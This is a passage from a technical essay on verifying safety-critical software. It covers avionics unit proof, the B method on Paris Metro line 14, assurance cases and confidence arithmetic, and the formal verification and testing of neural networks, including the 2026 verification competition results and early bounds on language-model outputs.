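A person has to do part of this work by reading. The second check can find a missing case but not a missing requirement. For example, if nobody has listed sensor failure as an input, the check will not reveal that a requirement for a broken sensor is missing. For the fourth check, Moy and Ledinot explain that any tool precise enough to be practical would miss some of the unwanted code, so DO-333 requires a review or another kind of analysis. A developer who replaces tests with proofs therefore needs more inspection in some places. The draft supplement required developers to return to structural coverage analysis if they could not show that the requirements were complete.

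### Unit proof at Airbus

Airbus had been replacing tests with proofs for almost a decade before DO-333 appeared. In a unit test, an engineer runs one small piece of a program, usually a single function, and compares the results with its low-level requirements. Souyris, Wiels and colleagues report in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* that Airbus had used "unit proof" instead of unit tests for some of its most critical software since 2002. Airbus negotiated this with the authorities as an alternative to the standard method. The software flies on the A380, the A400M and the A350.

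An engineer first writes each function's low-level requirements in logic, as conditions that must hold before and after the function runs. A programmer then writes the function in C. A tool called Caveat identifies the data the function uses, and an engineer compares this with the design. Caveat then tries to prove that the code meets its requirements, and the engineer examines whatever it could not prove.

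Caveat proves each function separately and replaces any function it calls with a stand-in. Suppose one function in the pressure controller correctly returns the pressure in sensor counts, at 256 counts per bar, and another assumes the number is in bar. Each could pass its proof, but together they would trip the controller at about 0.03 bar. Souyris and colleagues call such mistakes design bugs and say that unit proof doesn't cover them. Airbus looks for them in integration tests, which run the functions together.

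The main benefit was less work. Moy and Ledinot report that unit proof takes less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because engineers can rerun the proofs automatically when the code changes. Dassault used proof to check that flight-control software could cope with abnormal inputs. The first analysis took about a person-month to set up, then saved about a person-month per release compared with manual analysis. The comparison is not with testing because Dassault had never checked these properties that way.

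Airbus later let engineers choose between proof and test for each function, using the same formal requirements for both. Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues estimate in *Formalise to automate* that unit proof can verify about 90 percent of the implementation, and that about 90 percent of the proofs are automatic once someone supplies the loop invariants. Assembly code and unusual C still need tests. Airbus wanted to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75 percent. It had not done so when the paper appeared, but the team was confident of reaching 50 percent on its first two projects. All these figures come from the companies and their partners, and they measure cost, not whether proof left fewer faults in the software.

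### Paris Métro line 14

The driverless line 14 opened in October 1998, and its safety software relied on proof from specification to code. *Météor* (Behm, Benoit and colleagues, 1999) presents the software as a successful use of the B method on a large project.

In the B method, developers start with an abstract model and add detail in steps until a tool can translate the result into ordinary code. At each step, a tool generates proof obligations, statements the developers must prove to show that the new version is consistent with the previous one. For the pressure controller, the first model might contain only the rule that three high readings in a row cause a trip. The next model might add a counter, and the developers would have to prove that it reaches three exactly when the last three readings were high.

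*Validation and verification of METEOR safety software* (Boulanger and Gallardo, 2000) reports that the line 14 model had about 115,000 lines of B and 27,800 proof obligations, all of which were proved. The developer, Matra Transport International, dropped unit and integration tests and kept only functional tests. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (Lecomte, 2009) reports that the model produced 86,000 lines of Ada and that nobody found a bug after the proofs, in testing or in service. The safety-critical software was still version 1.0 in 2009.

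The method has since worked on a larger program. CLEARSY's *Development of SIL4 safety software for the fixed automatisms* lists 186,440 lines of safety-critical Ada and 62,056 proofs for a controller on the automatic shuttle at Roissy airport. That is about one proof for every three lines of code, the same ratio as on Metro line 14, so the number of proofs seems to grow in proportion to the length of the program.

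RATP, the metro's operator, validated the line 14 software independently, using its own models to decide whether test results were correct. Boulanger and Gallardo report that it ran more than 5,000 tests, made 400 safety criticisms of the specifications and found 110 anomalies in the safety-critical software. Matra corrected all the safety-critical anomalies before the latest release. Some of the anomalies may predate the final proofs, because RATP worked in parallel with the developer. Others may have been places where the code matched a faulty specification. The published count does not separate the two. Lecomte's claim of "no bugs after the proofs" may well be accurate, but it leaves out much of the work that made the software safe.

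RATP also found many errors in the data describing the track and trains. The proofs assumed that these data had certain properties, so RATP built a tool that worked backwards from the generated data to the original descriptions and compared the two.

Lecomte, who works for a company that develops software with B, gives two examples of proofs that were not enough. An automatic pilot for another metro could not stop a train at one platform because its specification was wrong. In the second example, developers had proved a model of a USB device correct, but the proof could not reveal that the model did not follow the USB protocol. They saw this when they animated the model and watched it run, which was closer to a demonstration than a test.

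### Why tests on the target computer remain

Brown and colleagues expected testing to remain mandatory and to be the main way to verify executable code, even with the new supplement. A proof about source code doesn't show that the program loads correctly, receives its sensor's signals or meets R2 on the actual processor.

Souyris and colleagues add a reason for keeping software tests that is specific to new aircraft. Manufacturers often develop flight-control computers and their software together, almost from scratch, so software tests also expose hardware defects. If Airbus cut these tests because it had proved the software, it might discover those defects later. The same would apply to a pressure controller with a newly designed circuit board, but much less to one whose board had been in service for years.

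### Trusting the tool

If an analyser wrongly reports that a command stays between 0 and 100, and engineers drop the tests because of that report, the mistake may go unnoticed. The developer therefore has to check the analyser's output another way or qualify the analyser, which means producing evidence that it is dependable enough for the job.

Moy and Ledinot say that developers rarely qualify a compiler because it takes so much effort to do so. Instead, they rely on tests and other checks of the code it produces. Developers on a project to install platform doors on Paris metro line 13 also had to test their code. They had proved their model but had no qualified translator to turn it into code for the Siemens controller. Lecomte explains that they would not have needed unit tests with a qualified translator.

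DO-178B distinguished tools that can insert an error into the product, such as code generators, from verification tools, which can only fail to detect one. Airbus qualified the prover Caveat as a verification tool. According to Souyris and colleagues, this meant running it on a representative set of cases and checking that it gave the expected results. The evidence for a claim about every possible input therefore rested partly on a sample of tests of the prover, and was not purely mathematical. The approach is still worthwhile because engineers can use the prover on thousands of functions.

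RATP went further with the prover for line 14. Outside experts reviewed it, and a second prover checked most of its mathematical rules. A committee proved the remaining rules by hand. A third, very small prover checked the second prover.

A tool is qualified only for a particular use. One that works with one set of options or on one operating system may fail with another, and Brahmi and colleagues report that the number of combinations grew sharply in older projects. Airbus's newer system detects an unqualified combination and runs the qualification tests automatically. DO-330, another supplement to DO-178C, now covers tool qualification in detail. NASA Langley's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* notes that formal methods tools had rarely been qualified, and NASA commissioned a study from 2014 to 2016 to find out whether qualifying them was feasible.

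### Assurance cases

Once a project has proofs, tests, demonstrations and inspections, someone has to explain why they are enough together. An assurance case does this with a claim, evidence and an argument connecting them. Holloway and Graydon add context, which defines the terms and operating conditions, and assumptions, which the case relies on but does not argue for.

A case for the pressure controller might begin like this:

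- **Main claim:** whenever the pressure passes 8 bar, the valve opens far enough and soon enough to protect the vessel.
- **The command is right for each pressure:** proof of the formula, and evidence that compilation preserves it.
- **The command arrives in time:** a calculated limit on execution time, and tests on the rig.
- **The limit is the approved one:** inspection of the code and the approval record.
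- **Assumption:** the sensor reports the true pressure.

Written out this way, the case clearly lacks evidence that the valve moves when the controller commands it to. All three pieces of support concern the command, but the main claim is about the valve. The controller could meet R1 to R4 on every check and the vessel could still burst because the valve had seized.

The proof and the tests may also be less independent than they look, because both take 25(p − 6) from the same requirement. If the vessel needs 40(p − 6) instead, another thousand tests would not reveal the error, but a calculation of the flow through the valve might.

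In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2015) distinguishes deductive steps, in which true premises guarantee the conclusion, from inductive steps, in which they only make it likely. Most cases contain inductive steps, and there is no generally accepted way to assess them. Some evidence supports the main claim only indirectly, by making other evidence more believable. Rushby interprets DO-178C's objective that high-level requirements be verifiable as providing this kind of support, because a reviewer can check clear requirements against the system's needs more reliably.

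Developers usually draw these arguments as diagrams, in notations such as Goal Structuring Notation, from the University of York. Rushby complains that parts of the notations lack a precise meaning, which is dangerous when different people write different parts of a large case. One engineer might use "pressure" to mean the pressure in the vessel, and another to mean the sensor's reading. People also tend to look for evidence that confirms what they believe, so a reviewer should try to find flaws in the argument rather than just follow it.

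The FAA-backed overarching properties could be the top level of such a case. For the controller, showing intent would require a calculation showing that 8 bar is safe for this vessel, and perhaps trials with operators. Correctness would rest on the proofs, tests and inspections for R1 to R4. Showing innocuity would require dataflow analysis and a review for leftover code. Each property can fail while the other two hold. For instance, with the vessel that can withstand only 7 bar, the controller fails only on intent.

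Developers would be freer to choose their evidence, which should help with methods the existing standards did not anticipate. But an assessor who now checks 71 objectives would have to judge an argument nobody has used before, and two assessors might disagree more often.

### The probability of perfection

Proof and testing produce different kinds of confidence, and Bev Littlewood and John Rushby proposed a way to combine them. Suppose an engineer believes that a program is fault-free with probability 0.99 and that, if it does have a fault, it fails once in 1,000 demands. A fault-free program never fails, so

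P(failure on a demand) = P(faulty) × P(failure if faulty) = 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

To show by testing alone, with 99 percent confidence, that the controller fails at most once in 100,000 demands, testers would need to run about 460,000 demands without a failure. At a minute each, the test would take over ten months, compared with three days for one failure in 1,000. The belief that the program is probably perfect replaces roughly ten months of testing, so it needs good evidence.

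The arithmetic is sound, but what the result means depends on the definition of "fault-free". If it means that the code matches its specification, the metro pilot that could not stop at a platform might have been fault-free. The result is evidence of safety only if the 0.99 also accounts for the chance that the requirements are wrong.

The figure of one failure in 1,000 also needs evidence. If the engineer can't rule out that a faulty version fails on every demand, they have to assume a 0.01 chance of failure instead of 0.00001.

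The 0.99 is the hardest number to justify. It could come from three places:

- **A track record.** If a team had written 300 similar programs and none had a fault, an engineer could claim with about 95 percent confidence that at least 99 percent of such programs are fault-free. Few teams have written 300 comparable programs, and nobody can be sure that a program without known faults has none.
- **A proof.** The 0.99 is then the probability that the specification, the model of the machine, the proof tool and the compiler are all right. If each has an independent 99 percent chance, the total is only 96 percent, and the chance of failure on a demand rises to about 0.00004.
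- **Testing.** Suppose the engineer starts with even odds that the program is perfect. If a faulty version would fail once in 1,000 demands, 4,600 demands without a failure raise the probability of perfection to 0.99. But if a faulty version would fail only once in a million, the same tests raise it from 0.5 to about 0.501.

In practice, then, the 0.99 is mostly a judgement. But engineers can get a useful result from a weaker one. Suppose they accept even odds of perfection, make no assumption about how often a faulty version would fail, and see n demands without a failure. If the failure rate of a faulty version is p, the chance that the next demand fails is approximately

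p × exp(−np) / (1 + exp(−np))

The chance of failure on the next demand is small when p is small, because failures are rare, and small when p is large, because the tests would probably have revealed the fault. It is never more than about 0.28/n, so after 4,600 demands it is at most about 6 in 100,000. The tests still have to resemble real use and detect every failure, but even odds are much easier to defend than 99 percent.

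Littlewood and Rushby developed the idea mainly for systems with two channels. Suppose a complicated controller fails once in 1,000 demands, and a small backup is fault-free with probability 0.99. Both can fail on the same demand only if the main controller fails on it and the backup has a fault. Whether the backup has a fault does not depend on which demand arrives, so if both probabilities are known, the engineer can multiply 0.001 by 0.01 and conclude that the chance of both failing on a demand is at most 0.00001. Multiplying the failure rates of several versions that vote can be wrong, because the same demands may be difficult for all of them. But if one misunderstood requirement could have affected both the controller and the backup, the engineer's doubts about the two probabilities are linked, and multiplying two best guesses may be too optimistic.

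### Whether to quantify confidence

Rushby describes himself as "more optimistic about, and supportive of, probabilistic methods" than the even-handed NASA report on which his own is based. One argument for numbers is that engineers already use them for hardware. If a valve sticks once in 10,000 demands, a plant owner deciding whether to spend money on a better valve or better software can't compare that rate with "high confidence" in the program. A number also makes its assumptions easier to challenge, as with the 0.99.

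In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway reviewed proposed methods for calculating confidence in assurance arguments. They found little evidence that practitioners could rely on them, and showed that the methods could give implausible results. For example, a developer who is 99 percent confident about each of DO-178C's 71 objectives and multiplies the figures gets an overall confidence of only 49 percent. A developer who makes one vague claim with 99 percent confidence gets a much higher score, even though the argument is worse.

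The objectives are not independent, and the program may be safe even if one of them fails. Correcting the calculation for these facts requires more numbers, and usually nobody has measured those either.

Numbers seem most useful for finding out which judgements matter. For example, lowering the probability of perfection from 0.99 to 0.9 makes failure ten times as likely. The engineers don't need to settle which figure is right if the controller would be acceptable with either, but they need more evidence if it would be acceptable only with 0.99.

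### Judging the product or the process

Souyris and colleagues distinguish product-based assurance, such as a proof about the code, from process-based assurance, such as evidence that developers followed DO-178B. They explain that the standard emphasises process because reviews and tests could not prove that software had no errors. As proof becomes easier, that reason gets weaker.

Evidence about the product is more direct than evidence about the development process, since even a perfectly documented project can deliver a faulty controller. Rushby points out that standards draw on experience with earlier systems, which becomes less relevant the more a new system differs from them.

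But evidence about the product covers only the properties that someone thought to specify. A disciplined process gives people several chances to notice a missing requirement, and the record of similar projects may be the best available basis for a prior judgement, such as even odds that the software is perfect. Some facts also come only from evidence about the process. A proof can show that a particular source file meets R1, but an assessor needs the configuration records to know that the controller on the vessel is running a program built from that file.

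## Trained neural networks: what can be proved and tested

Suppose the plant's engineers replace the controller's formula with a trained neural network that takes the pressure and returns the valve command. Checking ordinary code largely checks its behaviour, but the engineers now have to check separately that the code runs the network correctly and that the network does what the plant needs.

### Code and behaviour

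The code is the easier part to verify. For each layer, a short program multiplies the inputs by the weights, adds up the results and applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative sums with 0. If engineers treat the finished network as the design, they can verify the program against it by the usual methods. Delseny and colleagues give the examples of checking the ReLU function, the absence of overflow and the accuracy of floating-point calculations.

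None of this shows that the weights are good. Suppose the engineers train the network on plant logs that include a week when technicians held the valve shut at 9 bar for maintenance. The network may open the valve too little at 9 bar, even though the program does the arithmetic correctly. Vidot and colleagues list biased data, mislabelled data and an inadequate learning process among the causes of such behaviour, and say that the usual verification activities cannot measure or prevent it.

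*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) explains that programmers used to write the rules that govern a system, but training now produces those rules from data. A specification therefore has to cover the data and the learning process as well as the code.

People train networks for jobs such as recognising a runway, where they have no formula like 25(p − 6) and no complete specification. But they can usually specify some requirements, such as the range of the output or how much it may change when the input changes slightly. Nearly all proofs about networks are of partial requirements like these.

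### Guarantees by design

Delseny and colleagues distinguish two kinds of provability. With a priori provability, engineers turn the required property into a constraint on the network's design. They then prove that any network satisfying the constraint has the property, and show that theirs satisfies it.

The easiest way to get a guarantee of this kind is to use ordinary code to clamp the network's output to between 0 and 100. R1 then holds whatever the weights are, and the three-step proof from the provability section still works.

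Other constraints apply to the weights. Suppose the command must never fall as the pressure rises. ReLU never decreases when its input increases, so if every weight is zero or positive, the network's output can't decrease either. Anyone can check the weights for negative values.

The constraint can also rule out the function the engineers want. The command after a trip is 25 × ReLU(p − 6) − 25 × ReLU(p − 10), which never falls as the pressure p rises but contains a negative weight. No ReLU network without negative weights can compute it, because the output of such a network can only get steeper as the pressure rises, and the command has to level off at 100. The engineers could use the network to compute the rising part and the clamp to level it off.

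Another constraint limits how fast the output can change. A function f is Lipschitz-bounded with constant L if, for any two inputs p and q,

|f(p) − f(q)| ≤ L × |p − q|

After a trip, the controller's command changes by at most 25 percentage points per bar, so L is 25. A sensor error of 0.1 bar therefore shifts the command by at most 2.5 points. A quick way to bound L is to add up the sizes of the weights along each route through the network, which here gives 25 + 25 = 50. That bound is sound but twice the true value, and the excess can be much greater for deep networks. Delseny and colleagues describe methods that enforce a limit on L during training or build it into the layers.

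A Lipschitz bound limits the effect of small disturbances, but it doesn't ensure that the output is correct. A network that always commands 0 has the best possible Lipschitz constant, 0. The bound also rules out sudden changes that safety may require. When the controller trips just above 8 bar, the command jumps from 0 to 50 percent. A network limited to 25 percentage points per bar would need a pressure rise of at least 2 bar to make the same change, so the trip is better left in ordinary code.

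### Checking a finished network

With a posteriori provability, engineers train the network first and then try to prove that it has the property. Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2)

Suppose the requirement is that y never exceeds 0. The simplest method is to calculate with ranges, as in abstract interpretation:

| Quantity | Lowest value | Highest value |
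|---|---|---|
| x1 − x2 | −1 | 1 |
| ReLU(x1 − x2) | 0 | 1 |
| x1 + x2 | 0 | 2 |
| ReLU(x1 + x2) | 0 | 2 |
| y | −2 | 1 |

This shows only that y is at most 1. For y to equal 1, the first term would have to be 1 and the second 0, which would require x1 to be both 1 and 0. The ranges don't record that both terms depend on the same x1.

Better tools keep track of the inputs by replacing the bend in ReLU with a straight line. When z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never more than (z + 1)/2. The second unit needs no such line, because x1 + x2 is never negative and ReLU leaves it unchanged. So

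y ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 − (x1 + x2) = 1/2 − x1/2 − 3x2/2

which is at most 1/2. This is closer, but still not enough.

The last step is to split the problem according to whether the first unit is active, meaning that its input is positive:

- If x1 is greater than x2, the unit is active, and y = (x1 − x2) − (x1 + x2) = −2x2, which is at most 0.
- Otherwise the unit outputs 0, and y = −(x1 + x2), which is also at most 0.

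The network is a linear formula within each case, so x1 cancels in the first one. The two cases cover every input, which proves the requirement.

### Why the cases multiply

One undecided unit gave two cases, two can give four, and 300 can give 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verification tools avoid most of these cases. They don't split a unit that is always active or always inactive, like the second unit above. They first bound each case with straight lines and split it further only if the bound isn't good enough, a method called branch and bound.

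The difficulty of proving a property therefore depends on how the network's weights are arranged as well as on what the network does. A program called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more undecided units, which makes the same property harder to prove.

Hard cases are also expected in theory, because network verification is NP-complete. A logic puzzle called 3-SAT helps show why. The task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list, such as "a or b or not c", is true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 when that clause is false and 0 when it is true. A network with one such unit per clause, and a few more to reject values between 0 and 1, has an input that makes all these units 0 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for checking every network would therefore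 quickly solve every such puzzle, along with every other problem whose solutions are quick to check, and nobody knows of such a method.

This does not mean that verification must take exponential time. Many computer scientists assumed that 3-SAT does, but Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* describes how that assumption was refuted in October 2026. NP-completeness also concerns the hardest networks, and the ones engineers want to check may be much easier.

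### ACAS Xu

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a tool that extends a standard method for solving linear inequalities to networks with ReLU units. They tested it on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that uses 45 small networks. Each network has 300 units in six layers, with five inputs that describe the two aircraft and five outputs, one for each advisory the system can give. The system gives the advisory with the lowest output. A property to verify might be that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

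Reluplex could prove a property for a whole region of inputs or find a counterexample. But runs took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. Delseny and colleagues wrote in 2021 that Reluplex could not handle the large networks then in use.

The same networks are now easy to check. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds per combination. The winning tool settled many of them in under three seconds. The property held in 139 cases, and in the other 47 the tools found a counterexample, which gives engineers a specific encounter to examine.

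A network could satisfy all ten properties and still give useless advice in situations they don't cover. The properties also concern only one piece of advice at a time. When an aircraft turns, the next inputs change, so the danger may lie in the whole sequence of advice. The pressure controller has the same problem, because proving which command it gives at each pressure does not prove that the pressure comes down.

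To prove something about the sequence, engineers also need a model of the aircraft or vessel. One set of problems in the 2026 competition combined a controller with a model of a small flying machine, and the task was to determine whether the controller keeps it stable. The whole network had 275 parameters. Two tools settled all 80 problems, and no other tool settled more than nine.

### The 2026 competition

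The competition's main track had 3,373 tasks, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, a tool called α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94 percent. Nearly a third of the tasks involve tiny networks that classify sentences, and without those the figure is 91 percent. Its results for some of the networks were:

| Networks | Parameters | Tasks | Proved | Counterexample | Settled |
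|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence filters | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 88.5% |
| VGG-16 photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |

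Size alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. The tool settled every task on the largest network but struggled with transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers, the design behind language models, multiply and divide quantities that depend on the input, and these operations are harder to bound than ReLU. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) found tighter bounds that verify many cases earlier methods could not, and the advantage grew with network depth.

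Memory is another limit, because standard tools keep all the weights and bounds on one graphics processor. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts techniques for training large models to divide the work among several processors.

The designers of each set chose its tasks, so the percentages do not predict how a tool would do on a new network. For CIFAR-100 and the transformers, the designers left out cases that a basic method could prove. The VGG-16 set has only 18 tasks, and in some, only one pixel changes.

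### Whether the verifiers are right

A wrong proof is worse than no proof, so the competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Several tools gave wrong answers. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN had one.

These counts may be too low. When two tools disagree, the organisers accept a claimed violation only if the tool reporting it produces a valid counterexample. If no tool finds one, a false claim of proof goes unnoticed. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks, 77 more than the winner. It may have been right, but the task designers had removed nearly all the cases with known counterexamples, so the result is weak evidence that it was. ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other tasks.

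Some tasks now have known answers. One set contains deliberately hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches are unlikely to find, and another encodes 3-SAT puzzles whose solutions the designer knew in advance. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want tools to output proofs that a separate program can check, as with ordinary software.

That would make it matter less who wrote the verifier. Vibecheck, the second-place tool, settled 3,108 tasks with no recorded errors. Its developers built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

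### How much a proof covers

Most of the image tasks are to determine whether a network gives the same answer when every pixel changes by up to a small amount, often 1/255 of the brightness range. A proof covers an enormous number of images, but they are all nearly identical to one photograph, so it does not cover other photographs or the same scene in fog.

Some tasks use more natural changes, but these are small too. In one set, a camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a fraction of a thousandth of a degree. The winner settled 99 of the 100 tasks in that set. Delseny and colleagues point out that the pixel-by-pixel distance between two images is a poor guide to whether they look alike.

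Training a network so that its behavior is easier to prove usually makes it less accurate. Konstantin Kaulen measured this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. One network classified 83.5 percent of the test images correctly, and Kaulen could prove for 66 percent that it would keep the right answer under changes of up to 2/255 in pixel values. A network trained for changes of up to 8/255, which are still hard for a person to notice, classified 57 percent correctly, with proofs for 35 percent.

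There is also a kind of proof about the average error on all future inputs. Vidot and colleagues describe bounds of the form

P(|r − s| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

where r is the true error rate, s is the rate on a sample and δ is the chance that the bound fails. For 10,000 test images that the engineers did not use in training, a standard formula puts the true rate within about 1.6 percentage points of the measured one, with 99 percent confidence. The bound assumes that images in service come from the same source as the sample, and it has the same statistical limit as any other failure-rate test.

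### Real numbers and floating-point arithmetic

Many verification methods assume that the network calculates with real numbers, but computers round. On an ordinary computer, 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3 comes to about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ instead of 0. A ReLU unit with this input would be slightly active, although it would be inactive in exact arithmetic. The result can also depend on the order in which the processor adds the numbers, so the same network may give slightly different outputs on two machines.

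Ladner and colleagues had to change the competition's rules because of this. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that missed the required conditions by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another produced an accepted counterexample to it. In 2026 the input had to meet the conditions exactly, and the organisers recalculated every output with one fixed version of the software. They acknowledge that borderline cases may still give different results on other systems.

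Engineers can allow for small errors by leaving a margin. If they prove that the command never exceeds 99.9 and that rounding adds at most 0.1, R1 holds on the real computer too. At least one tool, PyRAT, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

The bigger danger comes from quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits so that the network fits on a small computer. Suppose training produces this network:

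command = 24.6 × ReLU(p − 6) − 24.4 × ReLU(p − 10)

At 16 bar, the highest pressure the sensor can report, the command is 246 − 146.4 = 99.6, and it is never higher at lower pressures, so R1 holds. If the controller rounds the weights to whole numbers, they become 25 and −24, and the command at 16 bar is 250 − 144 = 106. The proof is still correct for the original network but doesn't cover the rounded one, so engineers need to verify the version they will install.

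### Code coverage and neuron coverage

Almost any input to a neural network runs all of its code, because the same instructions process every layer. If the programmer writes ReLU as a decision, two readings, 5 bar and 12 bar, are enough for full statement, decision and MC/DC coverage. Full coverage is therefore almost no evidence that the weights are right.

In 2017 the developers of the testing tool DeepXplore proposed neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that at least one test activates strongly. According to Delseny and colleagues, the developers argued that high coverage reduces the risk of behaviour in service that testing did not reveal. The tool also searched for images on which several networks disagreed.

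A high score is easy to get with a small network. Suppose training produces

command = 50 × ReLU(p − 8) − 50 × ReLU(p − 10)

A single test at 12 bar activates both units, so neuron coverage is 100 percent, and the command is 200 − 100 = 100, the correct value. But at 9 bar the network commands 50 percent instead of 75. Each output depends on the values of both units together, so a test that activates them checks only one combination of values.

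Later studies support this criticism. In 2019 Zenan Li and colleagues argued that tests designed to raise coverage find errors mainly because they search for adversarial inputs, not because coverage is high. In 2020 Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues generated tests with different levels of neuron coverage and found that higher coverage led to fewer detected defects and less natural images. An unused unit may still be worth investigating, but a coverage score is not good evidence that the network is correct.

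Other researchers use the network's internal state to find new tests. They alter an image slightly and keep the new version if it produces a state unlike any seen before. This seems a better use of the idea, because the measure is only needed for choosing what to try next.

### The missing oracle

A tester can generate a million runway images, but each one needs a correct answer to compare with the network's output. Delseny and colleagues observe that an automatic oracle, a program that supplies those answers, is hard to build for such a task without machine learning. An oracle that uses machine learning could also be wrong.

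People can label the images, but this is slow, and small differences in procedure matter. Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, by closely following the original method. Existing models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new set. Delseny and colleagues quote a conjecture that small variations in the human labelling caused the drop. Whatever the cause, a model's score on one test set can be a poor guide to its score on another.

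Partial oracles do not need labels. DeepXplore compares several networks, and if two disagree, at least one is wrong. Testers can also compare a network before and after quantization, which would have revealed the command of 106 percent without anyone knowing the right value. But if all the networks learned from the same mislabelled data, they may agree on a wrong answer.

### How much credit simulation deserves

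Simulated test data comes with the right answers, because a program that draws a stop sign has already recorded that the image contains one. Testers can also simulate situations that are too rare or dangerous to stage. VerifAI, a toolkit that Delseny and colleagues describe, connects a network to a simulator. It uses a language called Scenic to describe objects and the probabilities of their positions and behaviours.

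A failure in simulation is useful even if the simulator is crude, because engineers can try to reproduce it with real equipment. But successful simulations are evidence of safety only to the extent that the simulator resembles reality. Suppose sun glare affects one in 1,000 real approaches, the network misses the runway in half of those, and the simulator does not include glare. The network could then complete a million simulated approaches without a failure, even though its true failure rate is at least one in 2,000.

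Engineers can measure the resemblance by repeating real runs in the simulator. A real run can fail only if the simulated version also fails or the two disagree, so

P(real failure) ≤ P(simulated failure) + P(disagreement)

If 300 real runs, chosen to represent normal use, all match their simulated versions, the engineers can be 95 percent confident that the disagreement rate is below 1 percent. Even with millions of simulated runs, they cannot claim a failure rate lower than about 1 percent unless they add more real runs or have a good physical argument that the simulator is accurate.

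The same limit applies to some proofs. Several competition tasks connect an image-generating network to the network being verified, so that the tool can cover every image the generator can produce for a range of settings. The proof is then not restricted to pixel-by-pixel changes, but it covers only generated images, and a real camera may produce others.

### What reaches large language models

Network verifiers do not yet work on whole large language models. The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, while popular open language models have billions. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) states that existing formal techniques are not readily applicable to them. Another obstacle besides size is that ordinary verifiers check a fixed relation between inputs and outputs, while a language model picks each token (a word or part of a word) at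 random according to a list of probabilities, then uses it as input for the next.

Researchers have proved some properties of small language models or parts of them. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies its method to the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a model from 2019. The method tries to certify that very small changes to the numbers representing the prompt do not change the next token. It succeeded for 54 percent of 50 samples at one setting, and for 40 percent with a larger safety multiplier, which eliminated the unsound certificates that the researchers had found. Because the guarantee depends on choosing a large enough multiplier, it is weaker than a proof.

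*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) studies circuits, small parts of a model that do a particular job. It modifies a model at the scale of GPT-2 and verifies a circuit that closes quotation marks, for a list of 1,280 prompts. It does not aim to verify whole language models.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) takes another approach, which works on models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. For a given prompt, the tool explores the possible responses as a tree, without analysing the model's weights. It always extends the most probable unfinished response, and an oracle judges whether each complete response is acceptable. Suppose the responses judged acceptable so far have a total probability of 0.70, the unacceptable ones 0.05, and the rest 0.25. The probability of an acceptable response must then be between 0.70 and 0.95, because the rest could all be unacceptable or all acceptable.

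If the developers require 99 percent, this prompt has already failed. Showing that a prompt passes is much harder, because the tool would have to find acceptable responses whose probabilities add up to 0.99. If each token in the likeliest response has a probability of 0.9, a response of 100 tokens has a probability of only about 0.00003, and the tool may need an enormous number of responses. This may explain why Wadhwa and colleagues' main result concerns risk. On tests for privacy leaks, insecure code and toxic language, their tool identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling-based method.

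Each bound applies to one prompt, so rewording the prompt requires a new calculation. To draw conclusions about many prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues check a random sample and add a statistical estimate. For every task and model they tried, they were 95 percent confident that at least 42 percent of a set of adversarial contexts were risky. The oracle, which can be a text search, a code checker or another language model, also has to be right, because the bounds apply only to what it accepts.

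Testing works on models of any size because testers only have to run them, but they again lack an oracle and have to find a way to choose realistic prompts. Another option is to verify a small network that guards a large one, as the sentence filters in the competition are meant to do. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which the filter then classifies, so a proof about the filter doesn't cover this conversion. The winning tool also found counterexamples in 61 percent of the tasks, so most of the regions contained points that the filter would misclassify.

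Ordinary code around the model can guarantee requirements by design. If a language model chose the valve command, the clamp would still guarantee R1. Wadhwa and colleagues object that anyone who has an open model's weights can remove such safeguards, but that matters less for a controller in a locked cabinet.

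## How aviation and other regulators apply verifiability to machine learning

With ordinary software, an assessor can follow the trace data from a requirement to the lines of code that implement it, but a trained network has no such lines. Aviation regulators want to replace the trace with a chain of evidence linking the conditions of use, the training data, the trained model and a written description of that model. In autumn 2026, the main standard for this was still a draft and Europe's rules were proposals.

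### The gap in the existing standards

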